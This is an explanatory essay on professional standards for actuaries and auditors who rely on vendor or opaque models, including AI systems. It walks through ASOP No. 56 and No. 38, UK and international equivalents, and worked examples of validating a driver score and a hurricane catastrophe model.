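# Professional standards for relying on models one did not build or cannot inspect

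## What does it mean to rely on someone else's model?

In the professional rules of actuaries and auditors, reliance means using another party's model, data or work as part of the basis for one's own conclusion. Both professions do this routinely. An actuary who prices hurricane insurance often takes the expected storm damage from a model that a specialist firm built and licenses to insurers. An auditor who examines a bank's accounts uses prices from data vendors and valuations from appraisers. The professional signs the conclusion, and other people act on it without seeing most of the material that supports it.

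US actuaries have had a written standard for relying on someone else's model since 2000. Its drafters were thinking of models that their makers understood. A newer question is whether such rules can cover artificial intelligence (AI) systems that even their developers cannot fully explain.

### What actuaries and auditors sign

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future events, such as insurance claims, deaths and pension payments. An insurer collects premiums before it pays claims, sometimes many years before, so it has to set money aside as reserves. In the United States, an actuary signs a Statement of Actuarial Opinion on those reserves. Under *Actuarial Opinion*, draft 2026 instructions from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, the insurer's board appoints this actuary and the insurer attaches the opinion to its annual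 statement. Regulators are the main readers. *Regulatory Guidance* (2024), from an NAIC working group, calls the opinion a valuable tool for protecting consumers. Directors also have reason to read it, because inadequate reserves caused a high percentage of insolvencies among property and casualty insurers, according to Huggins Actuarial's *How (and Why) to Read a Statement of Actuarial Opinion*.

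Auditors examine the financial statements that a company's management prepares, and give an opinion on whether the statements present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. For US public companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 3101* sets the form of the report. The audit firm signs the report and addresses it to the shareholders and the board of directors. Lenders, bondholders and people considering buying shares also use it.

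Neither professional could do all the underlying work first-hand. There is too much of it, so auditors examine evidence "on a test basis", which means they sample it. Some of the work also requires skills they lack. As the PCAOB noted in its *Adoption of Amendments on the Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* (2018), many companies use specialists, people with expertise outside accounting and auditing, to produce information for their financial statements, and auditors often use that work as evidence. Auditors must also be independent of the company, and an auditor who had built the company's valuation model would be checking their own work.

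### Who writes the rules, and which of them bind

Five bodies write most of the rules in question.

- The Actuarial Standards Board (ASB) sets standards of practice for actuaries working in the United States.
- The International Actuarial Association (IAA), whose members are national actuarial associations, publishes model standards that those associations can adopt or adapt.
- The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets UK standards for both actuarial work and auditing, and runs enforcement arrangements for both professions.
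- The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing, which bind auditors in countries that adopt them.
- The PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation that Congress established, sets standards for audits of US public companies, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. Its standards need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

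These bodies also publish a good deal that is not binding. The Actuarial Standards Board (ASB) explains the distinction in *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 1* (2013). Its Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs) bind members of the US actuarial organisations, and an actuary who fails to comply breaches the profession's code of conduct and faces its disciplinary process. Practice notes, textbooks and research papers are not binding. Neither are exposure drafts, which are versions of a proposed standard published for comment, or finished ASOPs before their effective date. For example, the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026) announced a draft revision of ASOP No. 41, on actuarial communications, in March, but the existing ASOP No. 41 governs until a revised version takes effect.

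In an ASOP, "must" means the actuary has no reasonable alternative, while "should" marks the normal practice. Departing from either is a deviation from the standard, but it is not a breach if the actuary discloses it in the prescribed way. "May" introduces actions that would often be reasonable. Most of US actuaries' duties toward models are "should" duties, so an actuary can depart from them openly and for a reason.

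The FRC uses "must" and "should" a little differently. In its *TAS 100* (2023), the general standard for UK technical actuarial work, "must" marks a mandatory requirement and "should" marks a regulatory expectation. Actuaries have to justify any material departure from an expectation. The duty to understand one's models is a "must". The FRC describes its guidance on how to comply as "persuasive not prescriptive".

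The International Actuarial Association's standards have less force. Its *International Standards of Actuarial Practices* carries a notice that they are models for national bodies and bind no actuary. The general standard, ISAP 1, is under revision. Greg Martin, who chairs the committee responsible, sent out a first draft in September 2025. His *Proposed Final Draft of Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (2026) invited last comments by 29 May 2026. On the audit side, the IAASB has begun a series of guides on AI-enabled audit tools. Its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* describes the guides as non-authoritative and adding no requirements. The IAASB plans to keep publishing them into 2027.

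### Attestation, assurance and materiality

Attestation is a practitioner's signed conclusion, given for others to rely on, about whether a stated matter meets stated criteria. The best-known form is an audit, in which the matter is the financial statements and the criteria are the accounting rules. The Wisconsin Institute of CPAs' *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* (March 2026) reports growing demand for attestation on cybersecurity, digital assets and sustainability. (The Auditing Standards Board belongs to the American Institute of CPAs and has no connection with the actuaries' board that shares its initials.) The criteria limit what a practitioner can attest to. A practitioner cannot attest that a model is "good", but could in principle attest that its predictions fell within 5% of last year's claims.

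An attestation gives either reasonable or limited assurance. An audit gives reasonable assurance, which *AS 1000* (PCAOB, 2024) describes as high but not absolute. The practitioner states the conclusion positively, saying that in their opinion the statements present fairly. Limited assurance rests on less work, and the practitioner words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the matter fails the criteria. To give an audit opinion, an auditor needs sufficient appropriate evidence, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. An auditor who cannot get enough must disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the engagement.

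The level of assurance describes the evidence behind a conclusion, not how accurate a forecast will turn out to be. Even if an auditor has reasonable assurance that an insurer has stated its reserves fairly, one bad court ruling can leave those reserves far too small.

Materiality determines how large an error must be to count. For US actuaries, an item is material if omitting or misstating it could influence a decision of an intended user, someone the actuary identifies as able to rely on the result. US auditors use a Supreme Court test, which the PCAOB quoted in its *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010, now AS 2105). Under that test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The actuaries' test seems easier to meet, and it concerns users the actuary has identified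 rather than a hypothetical investor.

Materiality also determines whether some rules apply. The main US text on models, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, applies only where the actuary judges that reliance on the model's output has a material effect for the intended user. It may not cover a hurricane model that affects three houses out of fifty thousand, but it would almost certainly cover the same model applied to a mostly coastal business.

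### What a model is, and where a user can look

The ASB's ASOP No. 56 defines a model as a simplified representation of relationships among real-world variables, entities or events. A model has three components: an input component that delivers data and assumptions, a processing component that transforms them into output, and a results component that translates the output into useful business information. The definition covers non-quantitative concepts as well as equations, and the output can be qualitative, which matters for software that produces text. The UK definition also allows qualitative inputs and outputs. The FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) treats AI and machine-learning systems as models if they meet the UK definition and actuaries use them in technical actuarial work.

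Suppose an actuary uses a vendor's software to price hurricane cover for a house worth $400,000. The actuary enters the address, construction type and value (input). The software simulates storms and the damage they do (processing) and returns an average loss of $1,600 a year. The insurer's expenses take 20% of each premium, so the actuary divides $1,600 by 0.8 to get a premium of $2,000 (results).

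The actuary can check the address and the value, and can redo the division. The middle is closed. Perhaps the software contains a storm with a 4% chance of striking each year that destroys 10% of the house's value:

0.04 × $40,000 = $1,600

Or perhaps it contains a rarer and more violent storm, with a 1% chance of striking and 40% damage:

0.01 × $160,000 = $1,600

The output is the same for both storms, and so is the premium for this policy. If the homeowner agrees to bear the first $20,000 of any loss, the insurer's expected cost falls to 0.04 × $20,000 = $800 with the milder storm, but only to 0.01 × $140,000 = $1,400 with the violent one. The premiums are then $1,000 and $1,750. An actuary who can rerun the software with the new deductible therefore learns something about the hidden part without inspecting it.

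The actuary learns from this how the software behaves, but the software could still be wrong about the coast. Checking for such errors requires outside evidence such as past claims, which may be limited. If a storm has a 1% chance of striking each year, thirty years of records will contain no such storm about 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30). Comparing a model's results with the available evidence is called output validation, and it doesn't require seeing the model's workings.

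An actuary can go wrong even when the software has no errors. The ASB's definition of model risk covers harm from a model that represents its subject badly and harm from misusing or misreading a model. For example, using a sound model of brick houses to price mobile homes creates model risk.

### Three sources of opacity

The middle of a model can be closed to its user for quite different reasons.

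**Withheld workings.** The vendor knows how the model works and keeps it secret, usually because the model is what the vendor sells.

A model's workings may be outside the user's expertise. An actuary, for example, may have complete documentation but lack the knowledge of meteorology or structural engineering needed to follow it.

**Unexplained workings.** Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why the model produces a particular output. This happens with many machine-learning systems. The developer writes a training procedure, which then sets the model's internal numbers, and there may be billions of them. The developer can look at every number and still be unable to say why a given input led to a given output.

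Actuaries have long had to rely on models that are secret or outside their expertise. The ASB began work on a modelling standard in the late 1990s, mainly because insurers were setting rates with earthquake and hurricane models that other professionals had developed. In June 2000 it approved ASOP No. 38, then titled *Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise*. ASOP No. 56, in force since October 2020, covers both actuaries who cannot get enough information about a model and those who cannot understand how it works. In both situations somebody does understand the model, so a vendor can show its files to a regulator or reviewer in confidence, or an actuary can ask an engineer.

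A practitioner relying on a model whose workings are unexplained has nobody to ask about them, and standard-setters have only recently begun to write about the problem. The FRC's 2024 guidance comes close to addressing it. The FRC accepts either direct understanding, which comes from reviewing a model's code and parameters, or indirect understanding, which comes from applying other tools and techniques to a model too complex for that review. But it warns that a practitioner who has tried indirect analysis and still cannot understand a model because of its AI techniques may be unable to comply with TAS 100, and may need to reconsider whether the model is fit for purpose. The guidance does not ban such models, and its warning concerns the practitioner's understanding rather than the developer's.

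Professionals have always relied on judgement that nobody can fully explain. An experienced appraiser, for example, may not be able to account for every step between seeing a building and naming a price. This suggests that reliance never really required a complete explanation. But an appraiser also has qualifications and a track record, can answer questions, and can be sued. An AI system may have a track record, but the other assurances are harder to supply.

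A single product can be opaque for all three reasons. A company that sells access to a large language model typically keeps the model's internal numbers secret, most actuaries could not interpret them, and the company's own researchers can interpret them only partly. Publishing the numbers would solve only the first problem.

### Four questions about reliance

A professional who is about to use someone else's model faces four separate questions:

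1. May I rely on it?
2. What must I check?
3. What must I disclose?
4. Who answers for an error?

Disclosing reliance, checking what one relies on, and taking responsibility for it are easy to confuse, because a single paragraph of a signed opinion can touch on several of them. The American Academy of Actuaries' non-binding *Property and Casualty Practice Note* (2008) offers sample wording for an opinion on reserves. The actuary discloses the reliance by writing "I relied upon data prepared by" a named person, then reports having evaluated the data for reasonableness and consistency and reconciled it to a schedule in the insurer's annual statement. Neither the disclosure nor the checks settle who is responsible if the data prove wrong.

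Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even when an actuary is permitted to rely on a vendor's storm model, how thoroughly they must test it is a separate question. Frank disclosure does not make up for a missing test, and an actuary who tested the model thoroughly may still be held responsible for its mistakes.

An opaque model is much harder to check than to disclose or to assign responsibility for. An actuary can disclose its use in one sentence, and a standard or a contract can assign responsibility for its errors without anyone inspecting it. But to check the model, the actuary needs evidence that it works for the intended purpose, and all of that evidence has to come from sources other than the model's inner workings.

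## When may an actuary rely on a model built by others?

US actuaries may rely on models that other people built, even if they cannot see how the models work. ASOP No. 56, which the Actuarial Standards Board adopted in December 2019, mostly sets out what the actuary should confirm, understand and test. It does not list approved models or set a minimum level of access. Many of the duties come with qualifiers such as "reasonable" and "practical", so how strict the standard is depends largely on how much those qualifiers excuse.

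Suppose an actuary at a car insurer wants to charge careful drivers less. A vendor scores drivers from 1 to 100, with higher scores for those more likely to crash. A ten-page summary lists the kinds of information behind the score (mileage, hard braking, past violations) and the years of data the vendor used. A chart shows that the riskiest fifth of drivers make about two and a half times as many claims as the safest fifth. The vendor will score any list of drivers the insurer sends, but it won't release the formula or the code.

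### Scope and materiality

The actuary first has to decide whether ASOP No. 56 applies. It covers actuaries in every practice area who design, develop, select, modify or use models, expressly including those who use someone else's model and are responsible for the output. The score must also pass the materiality test, and a score that moves premiums by 30% easily passes.

The standard also covers only the actuary's own responsibilities. Suppose the insurer's data science team chose the score and built the new rates, and the actuary only reviews them. The actuary should then apply the standard as far as is practicable within the assignment and be "reasonably satisfied" that the work followed it. This makes sense for a reviewer with a week and a narrow brief. But ASOPs bind actuaries, not their employers, so an insurer could in principle divide the work so that no actuary is responsible for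 the vendor's model.

Practitioners seem to read the standard's scope broadly. In *Modeling—for Pension Actuaries* (2023), a non-binding practice note, the American Academy of Actuaries' pension committee considers the standard to cover an actuary who values a basic pension plan with ordinary valuation software, even if hardly any of the coding has changed since the previous year. The committee also includes predictive models, such as neural networks. It would generally leave out calculations that involve no actuarial judgement, such as a table of averages or a tax limit set by a prescribed formula.

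### Purpose and understanding

Under Section 3.1 of ASOP No. 56, an actuary who selects a model should use professional judgement to confirm that it reasonably meets its intended purpose, meaning the question it addresses in a particular assignment. An actuary who uses a model should make reasonable efforts to confirm that its structure, data, assumptions, controls and testing are consistent with that purpose.

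A developer may have built the model to answer a different question. The American Academy of Actuaries gives the example of an actuary who uses a program for annual pension funding valuations to generate cash flows for an investment study. The standard permits this, but the actuary needs to understand the original purpose to judge how far it differs from the new one. In the car insurance example, the vendor built the score to rank drivers by how often they claim. The insurer already charges more to young drivers and to people with past accidents, so its actuary needs to know what the score adds to the current rates.

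Assessing the structure includes checking whether the model has the right level of detail and whether there is a material risk of overfitting. An overfitted model matches the data used to build it so closely that it predicts new data much less well. The vendor's summary can help the actuary judge the level of detail, but a chart drawn from the vendor's own development data isn't enough to determine whether the score is overfitted.

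Under section 3.2, an actuary who communicates a model's results should understand the model's basic operations, important dependencies, major sensitivities and known weaknesses, as well as any limits on data or time that could materially affect its fitness for the purpose. Because the duty covers only known weaknesses, an actuary can meet it without searching for new ones. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, actuaries can get this understanding from the developer's documentation, from the developer in person, or from other people who have used the model for a similar purpose, none of which involves reading code.

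### When the workings are closed

Section 3.4 deals with models that other people designed, developed or modified. It has a special rule for an actuary whose access or understanding is limited. The actuary should disclose the extent of the reliance and make "a reasonable attempt to have a basic understanding of the model". This covers four items, "as appropriate":

- the developer's original purpose for the model
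- how the model generally operates
- its major sensitivities and dependencies
- its key strengths and limitations

The vendor's summary probably covers the model's purpose and general operation. The actuary would have to ask about the rest, including which inputs affect the score most and whether the score works for people who have been driving for less than a year or who refuse to share data from their phones.

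These four items overlap heavily with what every actuary should already do under section 3.2. The main difference under section 3.4 is that an actuary with limited access should make a reasonable attempt to understand the model, while one with full access should understand it. An actuary who asks the vendor sensible questions and gets poor answers has arguably met section 3.4. Section 3.1 still applies, though, and a vendor's refusal to answer would be a reason to doubt the product.

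Under the section's last sentence, actuaries who rely on models developed by others should make "practical efforts" to comply with the standard's other applicable sections. The American Academy of Actuaries thinks that what is practical depends on the circumstances, and gives the example of an actuary whose firm chose the valuation software. This actuary may not have access to the software's documentation, but should have access to the documentation for the particular plan's valuation. Similarly, our pricing actuary can be excused for not knowing the vendor's formula, but should know how the insurer prepares the data it sends and uses the scores it receives.

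An actuary may also rely on experts in the fields that went into the model. Section 3.5 lists four things the actuary may consider in deciding how far to do so:

- whether the people concerned are experts in the field
- how far experts have reviewed or validated the model, and whether they disagree about anything that could matter for its use
- whether industry or regulatory standards apply to the model, and whether anyone has certified that it meets them
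- whether the underlying science is likely to produce useful models for the purpose

The consideration about science is a useful check on the one about expertise, because someone can be a leading expert in a subject that predicts very little. The vendor's statisticians may be excellent, but they are describing their employer's product, so an outside review would be worth more. The standard uses the word "may", so an actuary who skips one of these considerations has not departed from it. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, the actuary has to decide whether to accept the expert's information or try to confirm it independently. The committee notes that the standard treats experts inside the actuary's own firm the same as outsiders.

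### Testing and output validation

Under Section 3.6, the actuary should evaluate model risk and, if appropriate, take reasonable steps to reduce it. How much is reasonable depends partly on the model's purpose and complexity and on whether the reduction in risk is worth the cost.

The standard distinguishes testing from output validation. The American Academy of Actuaries describes testing as checking whether the model was built correctly, and output validation as checking whether its results are realistic. The two overlap in practice, and the standard lists varying the key assumptions under both.

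Some validation needs only arithmetic. The committee suggests checking a change in pension liabilities against their duration, a measure of how strongly they respond to interest rates. Suppose a plan has liabilities of $100 million and a duration of 12, so that a fall of one percentage point in rates raises the liabilities by about 12%. If rates fall by half a point, the liabilities should rise by about $6 million:

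12 × 0.5% × $100 million = $6 million

If the software reports a rise of $15 million, the actuary can tell without seeing the code that either the software is wrong or something else has changed.

Under section 3.6.1, testing "may include" reconciling the inputs to their source, checking formulas, logic and table references, varying key assumptions, and reconciling the output to earlier runs. Our pricing actuary can check that the insurer sent the right licence numbers, and can submit the same drivers twice to see whether the scores change. If the vendor accepts invented drivers, the actuary can also raise one driver's mileage while keeping everything else the same. But the actuary can't check the formulas, because the vendor has kept them secret. This is the only listed test that is plainly impossible in the example, and because it is optional, the actuary can skip it and still comply if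 the other tests are sufficient.

Under Section 3.6.2, which is firmer, the actuary should validate that the output reasonably represents what is being modeled. Possible methods include comparing the output with historical results or with the output of an alternative model, trying the model on data held back from its development, and running statistical tests.

Suppose the insurer has records for 50,000 drivers it covered last year. The actuary asks the vendor to score them using only information from before the year began, so that last year's crashes can't affect the scores. The actuary then ranks the drivers by score and divides them into five groups of 10,000. The table shows invented results for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring groups.

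| Group of 10,000 drivers | Claims the current rates predicted | Actual claims | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest fifth by score | 500 | 410 | 0.82 |
| Riskiest fifth by score | 800 | 1,000 | 1.25 |

The riskiest group made 1,000 ÷ 410 = 2.4 times as many claims as the safest, so the vendor's chart was about right. However, the insurer's current rates already predicted part of that difference. The score adds a factor of 1.25 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.5. An actuary who applied the vendor's ratio on top of the existing rates would charge many drivers twice for the same risk. The score is accurate and the vendor has been honest, but the vendor's ratio measures the whole difference in claims, and the actuary needs only the part that current rates miss.

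These results are unlikely to be due to chance. If claims are roughly independent, a prediction of 500 claims will typically be off by about 22, the square root of 500. The prediction for the safest group was off by 90. For the riskiest group, it was off by 200, compared with a typical error of 28.

This comparison still has limits. The actuary has to ask whether the vendor used this insurer's claims to develop the score, because if it did, the comparison does not test the score on new data and will make it look more accurate than it is. The comparison also covers how often drivers claim but not how much each claim costs. And if the vendor later changes the formula, the actuary will have validated a product that the insurer no longer uses. Section 3.6.4 allows an actuary to rely on others for governance and controls, where appropriate, which could include the vendor's process for managing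 such changes.

### Must an actuary ever decline a model?

ASOP No. 56 has no clause directing an actuary to decline a model. This seems to be a gap, because the same board wrote such a clause for data.

Someone could still argue that the other provisions imply a duty to decline. An actuary selecting a model should confirm that it reasonably meets the intended purpose. The actuary should also validate the output, and section 3.6.2 has no exception for models whose workings the actuary cannot inspect. An actuary who can do neither seems to have no compliant way to use the model.

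I don't think this argument fully works. The sentence about "practical efforts" covers the other applicable sections, including the one on validation, so an actuary who has tried every practical form of validation and learned little can cite it. The limits of scope may also help the actuary if someone else is responsible for the model's output. These are also only "should" duties, which allow an actuary to depart from them and disclose it.

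But "practical efforts" only helps an actuary who was unable to get evidence. If the vendor launches a score for owners of a new type of vehicle and nobody has any claims history for it, the actuary can compare the score with an alternative model and check that it responds sensibly to changes in the inputs, but can't do much more. In that case, ASOP No. 56 seems to let the actuary go ahead and disclose the weakness. If there is plenty of claims history and it shows that the score predicts nothing, "practical efforts" no longer justifies using the model, because validation was practical and the model failed.

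Even then, ASOP No. 56 doesn't explicitly require the actuary to decline. The actuary could look for a better model or use the score for something less important. The strongest basis for refusing is probably the profession's code of conduct, which requires actuaries to work "with skill and care". The American Academy of Actuaries points out that this duty applies to every model an actuary uses in professional work, including those outside ASOP No. 56. An actuary could hardly show skill and care while pricing with a score they know to be useless, whatever they disclosed about it.

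### Data that others supply

For data, ASOP No. 56 refers actuaries to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23* (2016). Under ASOP No. 23, the people who supply data are responsible for its accuracy and completeness, and the actuary may rely on the data after reviewing it.

In a data review, the actuary checks whether the data's obvious characteristics seem reasonable and consistent for the assignment. The actuary should make a reasonable effort to find out what each data element means and to spot questionable values and significant inconsistencies. For opinions on reserves, the 2010 edition of the *Property and Casualty Practice Note* describes the aim as catching the significant errors that an actuary would ordinarily notice during the analysis. An actuary may skip the review if it is unnecessary or impractical, but should disclose that and explain why.

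ASOP No. 23 doesn't require an actuary to audit the data, which would mean examining its accuracy and completeness formally and systematically. The actuary also doesn't have to find out whether someone falsified the data, or collect more data just to look for errors.

Suppose the actuary does a simple count and finds that 4,000 of the 50,000 drivers scored exactly 50. When asked, the vendor explains that it returns 50 whenever it finds no record of the driver, so for them 50 means "unknown" and not "average risk". The actuary could get better records for those drivers, or price them as a separate group and disclose the adjustment. If the results would still be highly uncertain or significantly biased, the actuary may finish the work but should disclose the problem.

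If the data are too poor to serve the purpose of the assignment, the actuary should obtain different data, complete the parts that the data can support (with the client's consent), or decline to complete the assignment. An exception applies where a regulator requires the actuary to use the data. This clause has no counterpart in ASOP No. 56.

The difference between the two standards raises the awkward question of whether the driver score is a model or data. The Actuarial Standards Board defines data to include information derived mathematically from other data, which seems to describe a score well. ASOP No. 56 also mentions the output of other models as a possible source of data. If the score is only data, the vendor is responsible for its accuracy and the actuary need only review it, but if the actuary is using the vendor's model, they should validate the output.

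The classification may not matter much for our pricing actuary. The score feeds into the insurer's pricing model, whose output the actuary should validate anyway, and the comparison with last year's claims would serve for both. The classification matters more for an actuary who passes the scores on to someone else without building on them. I think it is safer to apply both standards, since a spreadsheet of plausible numbers between 1 and 100 would pass a review even if the vendor had generated them at random.

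### How international and UK rules compare

The section on reliance in the International Actuarial Association's *International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (2018), or ISAP 1, covers data, other professionals' opinions and supporting analyses, but expressly excludes assumptions and methodology. So an actuary can't treat a vendor's method like other information from an outside party.

The rules on models in ISAP 1 are in some ways stricter than those in ASOP No. 56. They apply to all models behind actuarial services that support decisions, and they have no equivalent of section 3.4 for models whose workings the actuary cannot inspect. The actuary should "understand the model" and be satisfied that its design, construction and operation are adequately documented. A ten-page summary would probably not be enough. Validation should include checking that someone can reproduce the results,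 at least in part, or explain any differences. Someone other than the model's developers should do the validation, unless that would be disproportionate to the risk.

ISAP 1 is easier to meet in another respect. The actuary only has to "be satisfied that" an appropriate validation has taken place, which allows them to rely on a good validation by someone else. All of these are also "should" duties, and a general principle of proportionality applies to the whole standard.

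ISAP 1 calls for more checking of data but is less strict about what the actuary does when the data are flawed. The actuary should take reasonable steps to review accuracy and completeness as well as consistency, for example by reconciling the data to audited accounts. This goes further than looking at obvious characteristics. But if the data cannot be satisfactorily fixed, ISAP 1 says only that the actuary should "consider whether" to decline, change the assignment, or do the work as well as possible and disclose the problem.

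National bodies can alter ISAP 1 when they adopt it. The New Zealand Society of Actuaries' *Professional Standard No. 90* (2025) is a customised version with mandatory status, although the published text leaves the effective date blank. Its section on reliance drops ISAP 1's exclusion for assumptions and methodology and refers to analyses by "other professionals or experts". This wording appears to make it easier to rely on a vendor's analysis than under ISAP 1.

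The revision of ISAP 1 now under way may not change much. Martin (2025), in *Exposure Draft of Proposed Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1*, gave the growing use of AI as one reason for updating it. But in an earlier memo, the International Actuarial Association (2024) described the possible changes as clarifications and expansions not intended to change existing standards of practice.

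The UK's TAS 100 is stricter because it makes understanding the model mandatory. Section 3.4 of the US standard requires only a reasonable attempt at a basic understanding, so a US actuary who makes that attempt and fails has still met the requirement. A UK actuary who cannot understand a model because of its AI techniques may be unable to comply with TAS 100.

The FRC accepts indirect understanding, so how well a UK actuary can understand the driver score they are buying might depend heavily on what the vendor allows. If the vendor will score invented drivers, the actuary can change one input at a time and learn how the score behaves. If the vendor will only score real customers, the actuary has to infer this from the differences among them, which is much harder.

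## How do actuaries check catastrophe models whose code they cannot see?

An insurer can test a vendor's driver score against last year's claims because 50,000 drivers have plenty of accidents. But a stretch of coast can go decades without a severe hurricane, so an insurer's own records may contain one or none. Actuaries still price hurricane cover with models they did not build and whose code they usually cannot see. The US standard for such models, ASOP No. 38, is in some ways stricter than ASOP No. 56.

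### Andrew and Northridge

Actuaries used to estimate catastrophe losses mainly from past claims. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026), a draft standard on catastrophe losses, describes the most common method. Actuaries calculated catastrophe losses as a percentage of all other losses over a long period, then increased their estimate of future ordinary losses by that percentage.

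Suppose an insurer has ordinary losses of $10 million a year. Over thirty years it also has $30 million of catastrophe losses, so the actuary adds 10%. In the next year a hurricane costs $150 million. Over the thirty-one years, the percentage is now:

($30 million + $150 million) ÷ $310 million = 58%

The charge for catastrophes has risen almost sixfold in a year, although the coast is no more dangerous than it was. The old charge was probably too low, but the new one could easily be too high.

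Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, insurers used rules of thumb such as doubling the largest past loss, which gave a worst case of about $8 billion, according to The Actuary's *Insights* (2025). Andrew cost them about $16 billion, and nearly a dozen insurers became insolvent. The Northridge earthquake hit the Los Angeles area less than two years later. According to the Actuarial Standards Board, the two disasters led actuaries to recognise the "severe inadequacy" of their traditional methods.

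A small Boston firm, AIR Worldwide, had meanwhile estimated Andrew's insured losses at $13 billion within a few days of the storm. This was about 19% too low, but far closer than the rule of thumb. The estimate tested only part of the firm's model, because it covered the damage from a storm that had already struck. To set a price, an actuary also needs to know how often such storms will come.

Many actuaries turned to computer simulations like AIR's, developed by teams of scientists, engineers and actuaries. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2000) explained that most actuaries accepted that these models might give a more realistic picture than the last twenty to fifty years of losses. But most were not experts in the science behind the models, and they wanted to know how much care they owed when relying on one. Australia's Actuaries Institute later wrote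 a technical paper for actuaries in the same position, with tools to help them become comfortable relying on others.

The 2000 standard applied to any model outside the actuary's expertise, but only in property and casualty insurance. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021), in force since December 2021, applies only to catastrophe models but covers every area of actuarial practice. Catastrophe models here include those of terrorist acts and pandemics.

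### What a catastrophe model contains

A catastrophe model combines four things:

- **Hazard:** a catalogue of simulated events, with their chances and their intensity at each location. The catalogue can include storms that have never happened but are physically possible.
- **Exposure:** the insurer's list of buildings, with their locations, construction and values.
- **Vulnerability:** formulas that turn an intensity, such as wind speed, into a share of the building destroyed. A model can have tens of thousands of these formulas, for different materials, uses and building ages.
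- **Financial loss:** the policy terms, such as deductibles and limits, which determine how much of the damage the insurer pays for.

The table shows an invented model with only three storms, applied to a $400,000 house whose owner bears the first $20,000 of any loss.

| Storm | Yearly chance | Damage to the house | Insurer pays | Chance × payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4% | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
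| Strong | 2% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $400 |
| Severe | 0.5% | $200,000 | $180,000 | $900 |

The insurer's expected loss is $1,300 a year. Most of it comes from the severe storm, which the house will probably never experience.

The insurer knows the house's value and the deductible. The vendor estimates how likely a catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. *How can rating agencies better gauge carrier cat risk exposure* (PropertyCasualty360, 2011), an article by a catastrophe specialist, describes the process as the same for every model and attributes the different results to assumptions about frequency and severity.

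The vendor may now also find some of these assumptions hard to explain. The Actuary reports that machine learning is increasingly used to build event catalogues and to relate storm intensity to damage.

### What ASOP No. 38 requires

Under section 3.1, an actuary who selects, uses, reviews or evaluates a catastrophe model should do five things:

1. Determine how far to rely on experts.
2. Have a basic understanding of the model.
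3. Evaluate whether the model is appropriate for the intended purpose.
4. Determine that appropriate validation of the model and its output has occurred.
5. Determine the appropriate use of the model and its output.

The effort should be in proportion to the purpose and to how much the output affects the analysis.

The second duty is stricter than its counterpart in ASOP No. 56, which requires an actuary with limited access only to make a reasonable attempt at a basic understanding. ASOP No. 38 makes no such allowance, even for proprietary models. When a commentator on the original standard objected that "basic" was too demanding and proposed "general", the Actuarial Standards Board kept "basic". The actuary should know the model's main components and how they fit together, which fields of expertise went into it, and how it was tested. The actuary should also make a reasonable effort to find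 out whether the model follows generally accepted practice in those fields.

An actuary could learn from a vendor's documentation that the model simulates storms from historical records and physics, and that engineers based its damage formulas on past claims. But the actuary would also need to ask who outside the vendor had checked this work.

Under Section 3.2, an actuary using a model that experts developed should consider whether the developers are experts in the field, how far experts have reviewed the model and whether they disagree about it, and whether anyone has certified it against industry or regulatory standards. ASOP No. 56 includes the same three considerations.

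Under ASOP No. 56, an actuary "may" consider these questions. One commentator wanted this softer wording in ASOP No. 38, but the Actuarial Standards Board refused. The Board also declined to add the fourth question from ASOP No. 56, about whether the underlying science is likely to produce useful models. The omission seems strange in a standard that covers terrorism models, although actuaries who use those models must follow ASOP No. 56 too.

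Actuaries can ask other experts to help answer these questions. For example, a meteorologist with no ties to the vendor could explain whether scientists disagree about the frequency of severe storms, and which side the vendor has taken.

An expert's credentials alone do not justify relying on a model. In the Actuarial Standards Board's *Comments on the First Exposure Draft and Responses* (2006), which concerned an earlier attempt to revise the standard, one commentator suggested that actuaries should be able to rely on anyone with a recognised risk-management qualification. The board replied that other professions may have different standards and that it considered the actuary responsible for deciding whether a model suits the assignment. Another commentator asked about neural networks and other AI models, and the board answered that the draft would cover such models if actuaries judged them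 to be outside their own expertise.

### Testing the output

The fourth duty leaves room for other people to validate the model. But under section 3.5, as under ASOP No. 56, the actuary should validate the output. The standard lists four methods that the actuary may use, depending on the purpose:

- comparing the output with that of another model
- comparing it with historical observations
- checking that results within the output are consistent and reasonable
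- changing the inputs and checking whether the output responds sensibly

The last two require only that the actuary can run the model. The actuary can check, for example, that a brick house has lower expected losses than a wooden one next door, or that a house near the beach has higher expected losses than an identical one well inland.

Changing the deductible can reveal more. If the owner of the $400,000 house agrees to bear the first $40,000 instead of the first $20,000, the insurer's expected loss falls from $1,300 to $800. The insurer saves $20,000 whenever a strong or severe storm strikes, so the actuary can work out how often the model expects this to happen:

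$500 ÷ $20,000 = 2.5% a year

This matches the 2% and 0.5% in the table, which a real vendor might not show. The actuary can ask a meteorologist and an engineer whether a 2.5% chance of at least $40,000 in damage is plausible for that house. In a real model with many storms, the calculation gives the chance that damage will exceed a given amount, averaged over all amounts between the two deductibles.

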